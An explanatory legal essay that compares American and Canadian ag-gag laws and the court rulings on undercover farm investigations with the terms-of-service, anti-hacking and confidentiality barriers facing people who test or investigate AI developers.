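# What agricultural gag laws teach about legal barriers to scrutinizing AI developers

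## Farm investigations, AI testing and the rules that restrict them

Agricultural gag (ag-gag) laws penalize undercover access to farms and other animal facilities or unauthorized recording there, or they dictate what a person must do with the recordings. American states began passing them in 1990, and animal-welfare groups have spent more than a decade challenging them in court. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also limit who may examine their systems and what examiners may tell the public, mostly through contracts such as customer terms, evaluator agreements and employee confidentiality clauses. Courts have so far issued far fewer rulings in disputes over AI testing than in the farm cases, so the farm cases are useful for understanding how such restrictions work and where they fail.

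*Fielding the Truth* (Colwell, 2026) traces the term "ag-gag" to a 2011 New York Times column by the food writer Mark Bittman, a critic of the laws. The Animal Agriculture Alliance, an industry group, prefers "farm protection bills".

### How an undercover farm investigation works

An investigator applies for a job at a farm or slaughterhouse without mentioning the animal-protection group behind the application, then works there while wearing a hidden camera. The investigator records for weeks because a single clip cannot show whether a worker's conduct was unusual or routine at the site. The group then takes the footage to the police, gives it to reporters or publishes it.

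In 2021, an undercover investigator working with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) filmed workers at turkey farms in Pennsylvania, which has no ag-gag law. The video showed workers throwing live birds like basketballs and trying to break their necks by shaking them. Nine defendants pleaded guilty to animal cruelty, according to the ABA Journal's 2024 article *Animal rights groups target laws that penalize unauthorized workplace videos*. A lawyer for PETA's foundation told the magazine that official audits rarely catch such conduct because inspectors usually announce their visits. He is an interested party, but his claim explains why these groups think they need deception.

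Undercover investigation is older than the groups that now use it. Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks undercover in a Chicago meatpacking plant before he wrote *The Jungle* (1906), and the public reaction to the novel helped bring about federal meat inspection.

### Ag-gag laws since 1990

Kansas passed the first ag-gag law in 1990. It banned entering an animal facility to take pictures without the owner's consent and with intent to damage the business. Montana and North Dakota followed in 1991. In 2004 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, published an "Animal and Ecological Terrorism Act". Colwell finds nearly identical language in several state laws.

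The larger wave of laws came after 2011. The ASPCA's *What Is Ag-Gag Legislation?* lists laws passed in Iowa, Utah and Missouri in 2012, Idaho in 2014, North Carolina and Wyoming in 2015, and Arkansas in 2017. The ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity that campaigns against the bills, reports that legislators introduced them in more than half the states. Most of the bills failed. When courts struck down a law, legislatures sometimes tried again with narrower wording. A federal trial court struck down Iowa's 2012 law in January 2019, and the state had a replacement by March. South Dakota followed Iowa's model in 2025, a year after a federal appeals court upheld two of Iowa's later statutes. North Dakota also passed a new bill that year, according to the ASPCA's *What Lawmakers Did for Farm Animals in 2025* (2025).

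Legislators have also banned drone photography over large livestock operations, in Texas in 2017 and in Kentucky in 2024. Federal aviation rules may limit such filming too. *FAA Investigates Drone Pilot Who Films Animal Abusers* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration is investigating a pilot who films farms from a drone. The cattle ranch in the case has asked the agency for strict drone regulations, arguing that legal flyovers threaten "food security".

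Canadian provinces began passing ag-gag laws in 2019, starting with Alberta. Ontario, Prince Edward Island and Manitoba followed, according to Sentient Media's *Manitoba Becomes Fourth Province in Canada to Pass Ag-Gag Laws*. Alberta's law treats people who get permission to enter by false pretences as trespassers, with fines of up to $10,000 for a first offence and $25,000 for a later one (Yeung, 2021). Ontario's 2020 statute covers people who take a farm job to expose cruelty (Law Times, *Ontario ‘ag gag’ law does not breach animal rights activists’ freedom*). A lower court struck down parts of the statute, but the province's Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling in June 2026, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's *Ontario Court of Appeal Confirms No Charter Right to Deceptive Workplace Access* (2026).

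### What the laws prohibit

Legislatures can forbid any step of an undercover investigation. *A State-By-State Guide to “Ag-Gag” Legislation* (Glenn, JoLee and Zimmer, 2025) sets out the American statutes for clients in the farm industry. The guide and the ASPCA's list together cover five types of rule, and many states combine several.

| Type of rule | Example | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
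| Lying to enter or to get a job | Iowa, 2019: deception that wins access or employment, with intent to cause physical or economic harm | Appeals court upheld it in 2024 |
| Recording | Kansas, 1990: entering to take pictures, with intent to damage the enterprise | Appeals court struck it down in 2021 |
| Taking records | Alabama, 2002: obtaining or possessing a facility's records through theft or deception | In force; no challenge pending in April 2025 |
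| Compulsory early hand-over | Missouri, 2012: farm workers who film apparent abuse must give the recording to police within 24 hours | In force |
| Civil suits for damages | North Carolina, 2015: employers may sue workers who record in non-public areas and use the material against them | Since 2023, unenforceable against newsgathering |

Penalties vary widely by state. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 14* (2025), deceptive entry and recording while trespassing are both Class 2 misdemeanors. In Iowa, a second offence of using a camera while trespassing is a felony, and Montana's maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. North Carolina and Arkansas rely on lawsuits, where damages can reach $5,000 for each day of violation.

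Whom these laws punish depends largely on the intent they require. Iowa and South Dakota punish deception only when the person means to cause "physical or economic harm". That requirement excludes an applicant who pads a résumé, but it seems to include an investigator who hopes that accurate footage will drive away the farm's customers.

Some of the statutes extend beyond agriculture. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Ag-Gag Laws* points out that the North Carolina and Arkansas statutes protect any private business, including hospitals and schools. On that reading, an AI developer with an office in Arkansas has the same right to sue as a poultry farm.

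Eight states have an ag-gag law at least partly in force in 2026: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Missouri, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota. Published counts are often lower. Colwell lists six, leaving out South Dakota's new law and Idaho's, which still bans using misrepresentation to obtain records or a job after a 2018 ruling struck down other parts. The ASPCA also counts six, though its state-by-state list includes South Dakota. The ABA Journal counted seven in 2024, including Idaho, before South Dakota passed its law. The total rises to ten with the drone laws of Kentucky and Texas, and to eleven with North Carolina's law, which still lets employers sue people who were not gathering news.

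### Three positions from which to examine an AI developer

An **outside tester** is a researcher or journalist who uses an AI system as any customer can, through a chat window or a programming interface that accepts requests from the tester's own software. The tester can ask the same question thousands of times in different wordings and compare the answers, but cannot see the training data, the models still in development or the company's own test results. Even with this limited access, independent testers have discovered models' weaknesses in languages with little training text and ways around their safety measures, according to a 2024 post by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University.

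The first legal barrier is the terms of service, the standard contract a user accepts to use an online product. Longpre and his co-authors found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited this kind of research, and that the companies could enforce them by suspending accounts. The second is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, which punishes access to a computer without authorization or in excess of it. Journalists have some reason to take this threat seriously. The same post notes that when OpenAI sought to have a lawsuit by The New York Times dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

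An **invited evaluator** gets special access from the developer, usually under a written agreement. The evaluator may test a model before release, or with some of its safeguards switched off, to find problems while there is still time to fix them. The barrier is the agreement, which can restrict what the evaluator publishes and when. The evaluator also faces a less formal pressure, because the developer decides whom to invite next time.

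An **insider** is a current or former employee or contractor. Only insiders can see internal test results, incidents the company has not announced, and the discussions in which managers decided to release a product despite known problems. They may have signed a confidentiality agreement (often called an NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information, and sometimes a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticize the company, even when the criticism is true and already public. Some reports are protected disclosures, which means the law shields the person who makes them from retaliation or liability despite these contracts.

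Farms have rough equivalents of all three: the drone pilot, the auditor who announces a visit, and the worker. The undercover investigator doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. She is an outsider who gets an insider's view by taking the job, and she can do this because she lies or stays silent about her purpose when she is hired. A tester who hides her purpose when she opens an AI account gains much less, because she sees only what every other customer sees.

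### The First Amendment in outline

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, but only conduct attributable to government can violate it. Lawyers call this limit the **state action** requirement. A legislature's ban on filming on farms plainly meets the requirement, but a company's decision to close a customer's account ordinarily does not.

When a law does burden speech, the outcome often depends on which of two tests the court applies. Under **strict scrutiny**, the harder test to pass, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law fails if another rule would serve that interest while restricting speech less. Courts generally use this test for laws that single out speech by its content. Iowa's 2012 ban on lying in farm job applications failed it in 2021. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, noted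 that the ban could make it a crime for an applicant to exaggerate her exercise routine.

Under **intermediate scrutiny**, the easier test for a law to pass, the law must serve a significant interest and fit that interest reasonably closely. The Eighth Circuit applied this test in January 2024 and upheld Iowa's ban on trespassers using cameras, citing the protection of private property. The trial judge had found the fit too loose because ordinary bans on entry and theft already protect property without restricting speech.

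Courts usually apply neither test to a **generally applicable law**, which binds everyone alike and does not single out speech or the press. In a 2023 dissent, Judge Allison Jones Rushing argued that North Carolina's statute was such a law because an employer could use it equally against a reporter and a business competitor, but the Fourth Circuit majority disagreed.

Courts are most suspicious of a **viewpoint-based law**, which burdens speech because of the opinion or side it supports. Jennifer Zwagerman, who directs an agricultural law center at Drake University, argued in the ABA Journal that ag-gag laws have this flaw because nobody would punish a person who went onto a livestock farm to do something positive. The Eighth Circuit rejected that reading of Iowa's 2019 law. According to Glenn and colleagues, the court saw the law as a permissible restriction on intentional falsehoods told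 to accomplish a legally recognized harm. The dispute is over the phrase about intent to harm, which critics think singles out hostile speakers and the court thought singled out the more damaging trespassers.

A **facial challenge** is a claim that a law is invalid in all or most of its uses, while an **as-applied challenge** contests only its use against particular people or conduct. Iowa's camera law survived a facial challenge in 2024 because it had enough plainly legitimate uses, and a federal trial court rejected an as-applied challenge to it in March 2025. The Fourth Circuit declined to strike down North Carolina's law entirely but barred its use against newsgathering.

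The Supreme Court has refused to review the rulings against the Kansas and North Carolina laws, so the federal appeals courts remain divided. Canadian courts apply the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and their decisions do not bind American judges.

### What each industry says it is protecting

Farmers' first argument is about property. The Beef Farmers of Ontario stress in *Beef Farmers Welcome Ontario Court of Appeal’s Decision to Provide Clarity* (2026) that a farm is private land, a workplace and often a family home. They add that unauthorized visitors can spread disease and distress animals. Glenn and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who lies to get in might deliberately contaminate food. The OSU Farm Office at Ohio State University also questioned the fairness of some undercover videos, describing them in a 2020 post as set-ups or as lacking the broader context of farm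 operations.

The evidence for these fears is uneven. Faunalytics' *Ag-Gag Politics* summarizes a study of government records and legislative debates from 2019 to 2021 in Alberta, Manitoba, Ontario and Prince Edward Island. Officials cited disease more often than any other justification, but the researchers found no evidence that activists had spread disease in Canada. Many of the records were heavily redacted, and the absence of a past outbreak does not rule out the risk. In South Dakota, the lead sponsor of the 2025 law told Bart Pfankuch of South Dakota News Watch that he had not heard of widespread efforts to infiltrate farms there, though a mink farm had had problems. The state's Farm Bureau defended the bill as "proactive".

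Reputation is a different kind of reason from disease and tampering, which a visitor's presence might cause. Damage to reputation comes from what the public learns, and accurate footage can cause it. Roger McEowen, a law professor at Washburn University who defends the industry's position, told the ABA Journal that even an accurate picture of a packing plant looks horrible to people who do not understand it.

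AI developers say their main concern is misuse. A researcher checking whether a model will help with a crime types much the same words as a person who wants the help, and the company sees only the account and the request. Longpre and his co-authors accept that the terms of service exist to deter malicious users, and that it is difficult to tell those users from researchers. A related concern is security, because a tester who publishes a working method for defeating safeguards gives it to everyone, perhaps before the developer can respond. Security researchers customarily report a flaw privately first for this reason.

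Developers also have trade secrets, such as training methods and the numerical weights that make up a model, which are valuable because competitors lack them. Protecting these secrets is a stronger reason to require confidentiality from employees and invited evaluators, who may handle them, than to restrict customers, who mostly see a model's answers. Customers still pose some risk, because a rival can collect those answers in bulk and use them to train a copy.

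The two fields differ most in the legal form of their restrictions. Ag-gag laws are statutes, so they bind people who never agreed to them, whereas most of the barriers to scrutinizing AI developers, apart from the CFAA and trade-secret law, are private contracts.

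## When lying to gain access can be punished

Undercover investigators usually have to lie to get into a farm, or at least conceal who sent them. American courts apply *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case, to decide whether a state may punish the lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made such a claim a crime even if nobody believed it or lost anything by it. Six of the nine justices concluded that the Act violated the First Amendment.

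The six disagreed about why. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four, one vote short of a majority. He refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech and applied a test close to strict scrutiny. But he accepted that a legislature may punish a lie that causes a "legally cognizable harm", meaning an injury the law already recognizes, such as fraud or defamation. He said it may also punish a lie told for material gain, such as "offers of employment". Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred intermediate scrutiny. He observed that valid laws against lying usually require proof of injury or cover only settings where a specific harm is likely.

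No opinion had five votes, so lower courts could choose between the two tests. They also had to decide how the exceptions applied to someone who lies to get onto a farm. Neither opinion settled whether entering another person's land under a false pretext is a recognized harm if the visitor damages nothing. It was also unclear how much weight to give three words about job offers, since the case didn't involve a job application.

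### The Idaho dairy video and the law that followed

In 2012 an animal rights activist got a job at an Idaho dairy farm and secretly filmed the work there. The Ninth Circuit described the footage in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the leading decision on these laws in the western states. The video showed workers dragging a cow by a chain around her neck, twisting cows' tails, and beating, kicking and jumping on the animals to make them move. Mercy for Animals, an animal rights group, put parts of the video online and identified the farm as a Burger King supplier. The owner fired the workers caught on camera, introduced new procedures and had the farm's animal welfare audited. One employee was convicted of animal cruelty. The owner and his family received threats.

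Idaho responded in February 2014 with a law against "interference with agricultural production". The Idaho Dairymen's Association, a trade group, drafted the bill and based it on an existing law on agricultural research facilities. The association's lawyer told legislators that farmers were vulnerable because they live and work spread out across the land. The association also wanted to stop undercover investigators from exposing the industry to the "court of public opinion".

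Several legislators spoke just as openly. One complained that the industry was being "tried and persecuted and prosecuted in the press". Another called the videos "a blackmail tool", and a supporter of the bill described animal rights groups as "terrorists". One legislator doubted that the bill would have surfaced if the dairy video had stayed private. Legislators also raised physical dangers, including the destruction of crops and farm buildings. They said someone had damaged a mink ranch's whole operation by tossing its breeding papers into a pile.

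The law made it a crime for a non-employee to enter an agricultural facility by misrepresentation, and for anyone to obtain its records that way. It also punished getting a job by misrepresentation "with the intent to cause economic or other injury". A fourth clause banned unauthorized recording of a facility's operations. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, compared with six months and $1,000 for ordinary criminal trespass in Idaho. Anyone convicted also had to pay the victim twice the value of the damage.

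The Animal Legal Defense Fund and other groups sued a month later, and a trial judge struck down all four clauses. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling against the clauses on entry and recording but restored those on records and employment.

### Why Idaho could punish some lies and not others

Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the majority, considered how the entry clause would apply to a teenager who books a table at an exclusive restaurant in the name of his mother, a well-known journalist, to impress his friends. He would risk a year in prison for entering by misrepresentation, whether he paid for his lunch or left before ordering. McKeown saw no material gain in merely entering the restaurant, and no harm that trespass law exists to prevent.

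The law could cover a restaurant because Idaho had defined agricultural production so broadly. McKeown noted that it also covered grocery stores, garden nurseries, beekeepers and backyard chicken coops, and she called the clause's overbreadth "staggering". She worried that prosecutors would ignore the teenager and charge the journalist. The legislators' remarks about the press added to her suspicion that the clause was meant to suppress critics. Idaho already had a trespass law that did not depend on what anyone said, so the state did not need this clause to protect property. In her view, the clause failed both Kennedy's test and Breyer's.

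The court upheld the records clause because a person who obtains a farm's records by lying deprives the owner of control over his property. The records may also contain trade secrets or breeding histories that competitors would value. The Animal Legal Defense Fund argued that hostility to activists had motivated the legislature. McKeown agreed that it was one motive, but she also found a legitimate purpose, which was enough to uphold the clause.

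For the employment clause, McKeown relied on Kennedy's words about job offers. The Animal Legal Defense Fund objected that investigators take farm jobs to expose threats to the public, not to make money. McKeown answered that the farm still pays them. The clause also required intent to injure, so she read it as excluding an applicant who merely exaggerates their education. She added that a reporter hired under false pretenses does not necessarily intend to harm the employer, and that prosecutors would have to prove that intent.

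The Ninth Circuit never decided whether an investigator intends injury if she hopes her footage will drive away the farm's customers. The clause covers injury to a farm's "business interests", which could include lost sales, so she might be convicted. Even then, she would owe the farm nothing for the effects of her report, because McKeown read the restitution rule to exclude damage to reputation and losses caused by publication.

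Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the entry clause, arguing that the law punished entries, not lies, and that a landowner may exclude anyone for any reason or none. Under the common law, a person who enters land without valid consent owes at least nominal damages, even if he does no harm. Bea cited an Idaho case in which a contractor offered a landowner $1 plus five cents for each yard of lava rock he removed from her land. He instead took rock only from the neighboring property and crossed her land to reach it. The Idaho Supreme Court held that he had trespassed because he had obtained her permission by misrepresentation. McKeown dismissed the case as a civil contract matter that left open whether the contractor owed any damages.

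Bea also cited a Wisconsin jury that awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages against a company that hauled a mobile home across a couple's land. That case shows how highly courts value the right to exclude, but it does little to settle whether deception cancels consent, because the couple had plainly refused permission. His best argument was that the majority had upheld the records clause because a farmer's records are his property, and a farmer's land is his property too. It is hard to see why losing control of records is a legal harm but losing control of land is not. McKeown's objection to the law's breadth is more persuasive, since Idaho could have protected farmland without threatening people who lie to get a restaurant table.

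### Iowa and Kansas

Three years later, in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2021), the Eighth Circuit reached almost the reverse result. Iowa's 2012 law punished anyone who got into an agricultural facility by false pretenses, or who knowingly lied in a job application while intending to do something the owner had not authorized. The court upheld the entry ban because it considered trespass to private property a harm the law recognizes, much as Bea had argued. It struck down the employment ban because that ban covered lies that could not have influenced the decision to hire.

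Lawyers call a lie **material** if it could affect the decision of the person who hears it. A job applicant's claim to five years' experience with cattle is material if false, but an invented hobby probably isn't. Judge Raymond Gruender would have upheld the ban on lying to get a job even without a materiality requirement. He cited Kennedy's reference to job offers and the Ninth Circuit's approval of Idaho's similar clause.

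Mondaq's *Iowa Ag Gag Law Update*, a commentary that welcomed the decision as a "huge win" for agriculture, noted that no federal appeals court had previously upheld an entry ban of this kind. It also said the ruling showed legislatures how to save an employment ban by requiring that the lie be material. Iowa had already done this in 2019, after losing in the trial court. Its new law covers deception about a matter that would reasonably lead the facility to refuse access or employment. The deception must succeed, and the person must intend physical or economic harm. The Eighth Circuit upheld this version in January 2024. In April 2026, the same court rejected another challenge to Iowa's 2021 law against trespassers using cameras, according to Inverse Condemnation's *CA8 Filming While Trespassing Is Not Protected by First Amendment* (2026).

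The Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, took a very different view of intent in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021), decided the same month as the Eighth Circuit's first Iowa ruling. Under the Kansas ban on entering to take pictures, consent obtained by deception did not count. The majority concluded that requiring intent to damage the enterprise made the law viewpoint-based. A state may not ban only the lies told by critics, even when it may ban the whole category of lies. Suppose two people lie to get onto the same farm, one to write a flattering profile and the other to expose cruelty. Kansas could prosecute only the second, because only she means to hurt the business.

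Kansas had a separate clause on destroying property, and its clause on pictures was aimed at people who wanted to show others what they had seen. This weakens the objection that arsonists and business rivals also intend damage, whatever their opinions about farming. Judge Harris Hartz dissented. Like Bea, he thought the First Amendment did not protect a lie told to get permission to enter private property.

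The table compares the clauses. The second column shows whether a lie had to make a difference, and the fourth shows the harm or gain the judges focused on.

| Law | What the lie had to achieve | Intent required | Harm or gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2014, entry | Entry | None | None from entry alone | Struck down, 2018 |
| Idaho 2014, records | Possession of records | None | Owner's loss of control over property | Upheld, 2018 |
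| Idaho 2014, employment | A job | To cause economic or other injury | A paid job | Upheld, 2018 |
| Iowa 2012, entry | Access | None | Trespass | Upheld, 2021 |
| Iowa 2012, employment | Nothing | To do something unauthorized | None if the lie could not affect hiring | Struck down, 2021 |
| Iowa 2019, entry and employment | Access or a job, through a material lie | To cause physical or economic harm | Trespass or a paid job | Upheld, 2024 |
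| Kansas 1990, entry to take pictures | Consent to enter | To damage the enterprise | Damage to the business, including from true reports | Struck down, 2021 |

Iowa's ban on lying to get a farm job survived in court because it covers only material lies, but that limit gives undercover investigators little protection. A farm would reject an applicant with links to an animal-protection group, so a lie about those links is nearly always material. The limit mainly protects ordinary applicants who embellish their résumés.

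Intent is harder for legislators to get right. McKeown suggested that Idaho could have narrowed its entry clause by requiring a specific intent. If a legislature in the Tenth Circuit followed her advice and chose an intent to harm the business, its law would be close to the Kansas one. Colwell places the Eighth Circuit on one side of the split and the Fourth, Ninth and Tenth on the other. That is a fair summary of which courts have struck down ag-gag provisions, but on lying to get a job, the Ninth Circuit is closer to the Eighth than to the Tenth.

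### Ontario's rules on false pretenses

Ontario's Security from Trespass and Protecting Food Safety Act, passed in 2020, treats consent to enter a farm as invalid if the visitor obtained it under false pretenses. The province acted after demands from the farm industry and about 120 municipal resolutions calling for tougher controls on trespass. A regulation under the Act covers two kinds of false pretense: any false statement that wins consent to enter (section 9) and false claims to qualifications (section 10). Entering without valid consent carries a maximum fine of $15,000 for a first offense and $25,000 for a later one.

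Farms use job interviews to screen out investigators. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Animal Justice et al. v. A.G of Ontario* (2024), interviewers commonly ask whether an applicant belongs to an animal rights group. They may also ask whether she has a university degree, apparently because they assume a graduate would only want the job to conduct an exposé. An investigator who answers truthfully does not get hired, and if she lies, she is a trespasser under the Act, even though the farm wants her there every day and directs her work.

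Justice Koehnen struck down section 9 but upheld section 10. He asked whether a lie had any bearing on the dangers the Act was supposed to prevent. A worker who invents experience with livestock could spread disease or injure animals, whereas one who hides her degree poses no such risk. This test differs from materiality in the American cases. A farm might well reject an applicant because of her degree, so hiding it affects hiring but not animal safety. He also thought a worker who lied to get the job, worked well and never told the public what she saw was highly unlikely to be charged.

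The province warned that his approach would let people lie their way into hospitals and abortion clinics to record there. He answered that recording farm animals does not intrude on privacy in the same way, and that judges could deal with such places case by case. His ruling also would not force a farm to keep employing an investigator. The owner could still dismiss her and order her to leave, because the Charter applies to the government, not to private employers.

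In June 2026 the province's Court of Appeal reversed him on every issue. Justice Miller saw the case as a demand for access to private property on the activists' own terms, not as a defense of speech against government restriction. Canadian courts accept such demands only in "extreme and rare cases", according to Hicks Morley. Miller thought the Act added little to the common law, under which consent obtained by fraud is ineffective. An ordinary employee presumably shares the employer's purposes, but an undercover activist may have other loyalties, and Miller held that an employer need not accept that risk.

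Miller also rejected the activists' argument, which had worked against Idaho, that the law was partly meant to keep mistreatment out of public view. McKeown had used legislators' remarks as evidence of such a motive, but Miller relied on the statute's text and stated objectives and found that its purpose was to protect the food supply from disease. The activists could still say whatever they liked about farms, and Law Times quotes him as saying that freedom of expression does not guarantee the conditions "most optimal" for getting a message across. That reasoning gives little weight to evidence, because a group that can criticize a farm but cannot show what happens there has a much weaker case to put to the public.

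The court answered in part that the regulation exempts journalists and whistleblowers who meet certain conditions. The journalist exemption extends to any organization whose main function is to inform the public regularly. Miller suggested that an advocacy group could set up such an organization as a subsidiary, or hire one, to conduct an exposé. None of the American laws in the table had a similar press exemption. If prosecutors and lower courts read Ontario's exemption as generously as Miller did, the province's law may leave more room for undercover reporting than Iowa's, though an advocacy group would have to reorganize its work to benefit.

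Animal Justice, the advocacy group that brought the case, has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal. As of September 2026 the court had not answered, and the law remains in force. The group says that one of its investigators filmed workers kicking and beating pigs at an Ontario farm shortly before the law took effect, and that the footage led to criminal convictions. It argues that gathering the same evidence today would be an offense.

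### An AI tester who uses a false name

An outside tester might open an account with an AI developer under a false name because she fears the company will recognize her and treat her requests differently. If the company finds out and closes the account, *Alvarez* does not help her, because the company is not the government. The farm cases become relevant if a state makes it a crime to obtain an AI account by misrepresentation.

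In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, she would have a good argument that the lie is protected. Like McKeown's teenager, she has lied to enter a place open to the public. She pays the normal price and gets the same service as other customers. The company may not want her there, but she has not taken its records or gotten a job.

The reasoning behind Iowa's entry ban would not easily apply to her case. Bea and the Eighth Circuit could find a harm in entry alone because trespass to land requires no proof of damage. Interfering with someone's computer is usually a different civil wrong, and American courts generally require proof of damage for it. Asking a chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions would not normally cause any. The CFAA is a separate risk, although in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal trial court ruled that researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job websites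 would not violate it merely by breaking the sites' terms.

Her position would be weaker if the lie got her something that ordinary customers cannot have. Some testing requires a version of a model with fewer safeguards, which a developer might reserve for approved security researchers. If she invented a job at a security company to get it, she would be lying about what makes it safe to give her access. Even Koehnen, who struck down Ontario's general ban on false statements, upheld the ban on invented qualifications for this reason. Using a false name is also more serious if the company has already banned her, because she is hiding a fact that would lead it to refuse her. If she opens one account after another to collect free credits, she is lying to get something of monetary value, which *Alvarez* plainly allows a state to punish.

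A legislature might try to spare ordinary users by punishing only those who intend to harm the developer. That would invite the objection that succeeded in Kansas, because the law could punish a researcher who used a false name to document dangerous answers but not a fan who used one to collect flattering examples. The Eighth Circuit might still uphold the law, provided the state could identify a recognized harm or material gain.

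### A journalist who takes a job at an AI developer

A journalist who joins an AI developer to observe it has a harder case, because she lies to get a paid job. *Alvarez* specifically mentions job offers, and both the Eighth and Ninth Circuits have upheld bans on lying to get farm work with intent to cause harm. A state could copy Iowa's 2019 law, substituting AI companies for farms. Whether she could be convicted would then depend largely on what she said and what prosecutors could prove about her intent.

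A journalist might avoid lying altogether. Idaho told the Ninth Circuit that its law covered only affirmative false statements, not omissions. Under a law read that way, she could apply under her own name, describe her technical skills accurately and say nothing about her assignment. This would be difficult if she had published under that name, since a recruiter could easily find her articles. It would fail if the application asked whether she worked for a news organization, because a false answer would be material.

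If the journalist did lie, prosecutors would still need to prove that she intended harm. She could say that she wanted to learn how the company handles safety problems and would have reported good practice as readily as bad. McKeown allowed for that defense when she wrote that not every reporter hired under false pretenses intends to harm the employer. The defense would be less convincing if the journalist had told her editor that she hoped to stop a product launch. In the Tenth Circuit, the journalist could also challenge the intent requirement itself as a penalty on critics.

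A farm investigator can film what happens in front of her, but the most important evidence at an AI developer is often in documents, such as test results or messages about whether to release a model. The Ninth Circuit upheld Idaho's ban on obtaining records by misrepresentation, which requires no intent to harm, and Bea joined the majority on that point. A similar law for AI companies could apply to a journalist who lied to get a job and then used it to copy internal safety reports, even if she didn't mean to harm the company.

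## Recording and collecting evidence on private premises

An investigator who gets onto a farm, honestly or by lying, needs a record of what she sees, because few people will take her word over the owner's. Showing the video to the public later is plainly speech, but courts disagree about the filming. A state can ban filming without much justification if it is only conduct that comes before speech, like the drive to the farm, but must defend the ban under strict or intermediate scrutiny if filming is part of speech.

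### The argument that recording is speech

Idaho's 2014 law, passed after the hidden-camera video of a dairy, made it a crime to enter a farm facility that was not open to the public and record its operations without the owner's express consent. The state argued before the Ninth Circuit that making a recording is not speech. Judge McKeown compared this to protecting a book but not the process of writing it. She also considered filming itself expressive, because the person filming chooses the angle, the lighting and what to include. Judge Bea, who dissented on the clause about lying to enter, agreed with her about recording.

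McKeown's point about artistic choices suits a filmmaker better than someone who takes measurements. Judge Carlos Lucero gave a broader reason in the Tenth Circuit's *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017). Wyoming had raised the penalties for people who crossed private land without permission and then collected "resource data" nearby, even on public land. The term covered any information about land or its use. A hiker who cut across the corner of a ranch and then photographed an elk in a national forest could go to jail for a year if she also noted the location. The maximum for ordinary trespass was six months, and prosecutors had to prove that the trespasser knew she lacked permission, which the new offense did not require.

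The environmental groups that sued needed to record locations. One of them, the Western Watersheds Project, gives Wyoming's environmental regulator water-quality readings with GPS coordinates. Another sent location-tagged photographs to federal officials to support a petition to protect a species. The first version of the law, from 2015, applied only to data meant for government agencies and ordered those agencies to expunge and ignore any data people had collected illegally.

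Lucero reasoned that much important speech begins with facts, so a government that could freely ban gathering facts could prevent a report without banning it. He admitted that taking a water sample is further from pure speech than taking a photograph, but a person committed the offense only if they also recorded where the sample came from.

Wyoming objected that the groups were claiming a right to trespass. Lucero answered that the state could punish everyone who crossed the ranch, but had to justify the further penalty it had added for those who went on to collect information. He contrasted Wyoming's law with the ban on travel to Cuba that the Supreme Court upheld in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). The traveler in that case had argued that the ban kept citizens from learning about the country, but it applied whatever their reason for going. Lucero thought a ban on going to Cuba to film or write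 about it would have raised a First Amendment question.

The panel was unanimous and included Judge Hartz, who later voted to uphold Kansas's ag-gag law. A judge can therefore accept that collecting data is speech and still think a state may punish lying to get onto a farm. The panel did not decide which level of scrutiny applied. The trial judge, who had dismissed the case, then ruled the provisions unconstitutional, as Courthouse News reported.

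The Wyoming groups asked the appeals court only about data they collected on public land. Filming inside a barn is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court has long allowed private owners to turn away speakers. Judge Robert Shelby (2017) addressed this problem in *Animal Legal Defense Fund et al v. Herbert et al*, when he struck down Utah's 2012 ag-gag law. He distinguished an owner's power to remove a speaker from a government's power to jail her for speaking. Without that distinction, a state could prosecute a customer for criticizing the governor in a restaurant, which is also private property.

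Even if recording is speech, a state may restrict it for a good enough reason. Idaho's clause failed largely because it covered only recordings of farm operations. McKeown noted that a visitor could film a vineyard's art collection but not its winemaking, and a workers' birthday party but not the abuse of animals. She applied strict scrutiny because officials would have to watch the footage to know whether anyone had committed a crime.

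Idaho said its recording clause protected property and privacy. But the clause did not cover photographs, and McKeown could not see why a video would do more harm than a photograph. Farmers could already sue over stolen trade secrets, invasion of privacy or, if someone faked a video, defamation. She concluded that the state wanted to keep "controversy and suspect practices out of the public eye".

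Some of these defects are easy to fix. A legislature could answer McKeown's complaint about photographs and birthday parties by banning those recordings as well. Shelby's ruling in Utah had a related weakness. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Herbert*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2017) reported that her colleague James Grimmelmann thought Shelby's reasoning did not quite work. Grimmelmann suspected that Shelby had been reluctant to rely on the legislature's obvious wish to suppress speech. If a court objects mainly to a law's wording, legislators can reword it and keep the same aim.

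### Iowa's law against trespassers with cameras

Iowa's 2021 law applies to anyone who commits a trespass, as the state's general trespass statute defines it, and knowingly places or uses a camera or similar device on the property. The law does not mention farms, and it applies regardless of what the device records.

Using a camera while trespassing greatly increases the maximum penalty. A trespasser who injures no one and does no more than $300 of damage faces at most 30 days in jail and a fine of $855. With a camera, the maximum rises to two years and $8,540, or five years and $10,245 for a second offense.

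Five advocacy groups challenged the law, and in 2022 Judge Stephanie Rose struck it down on its face. Iowa already banned filming people through the windows of their homes and secretly filming them undressed, and Rose asked what the new law could add, apart from targeting groups like the plaintiffs.

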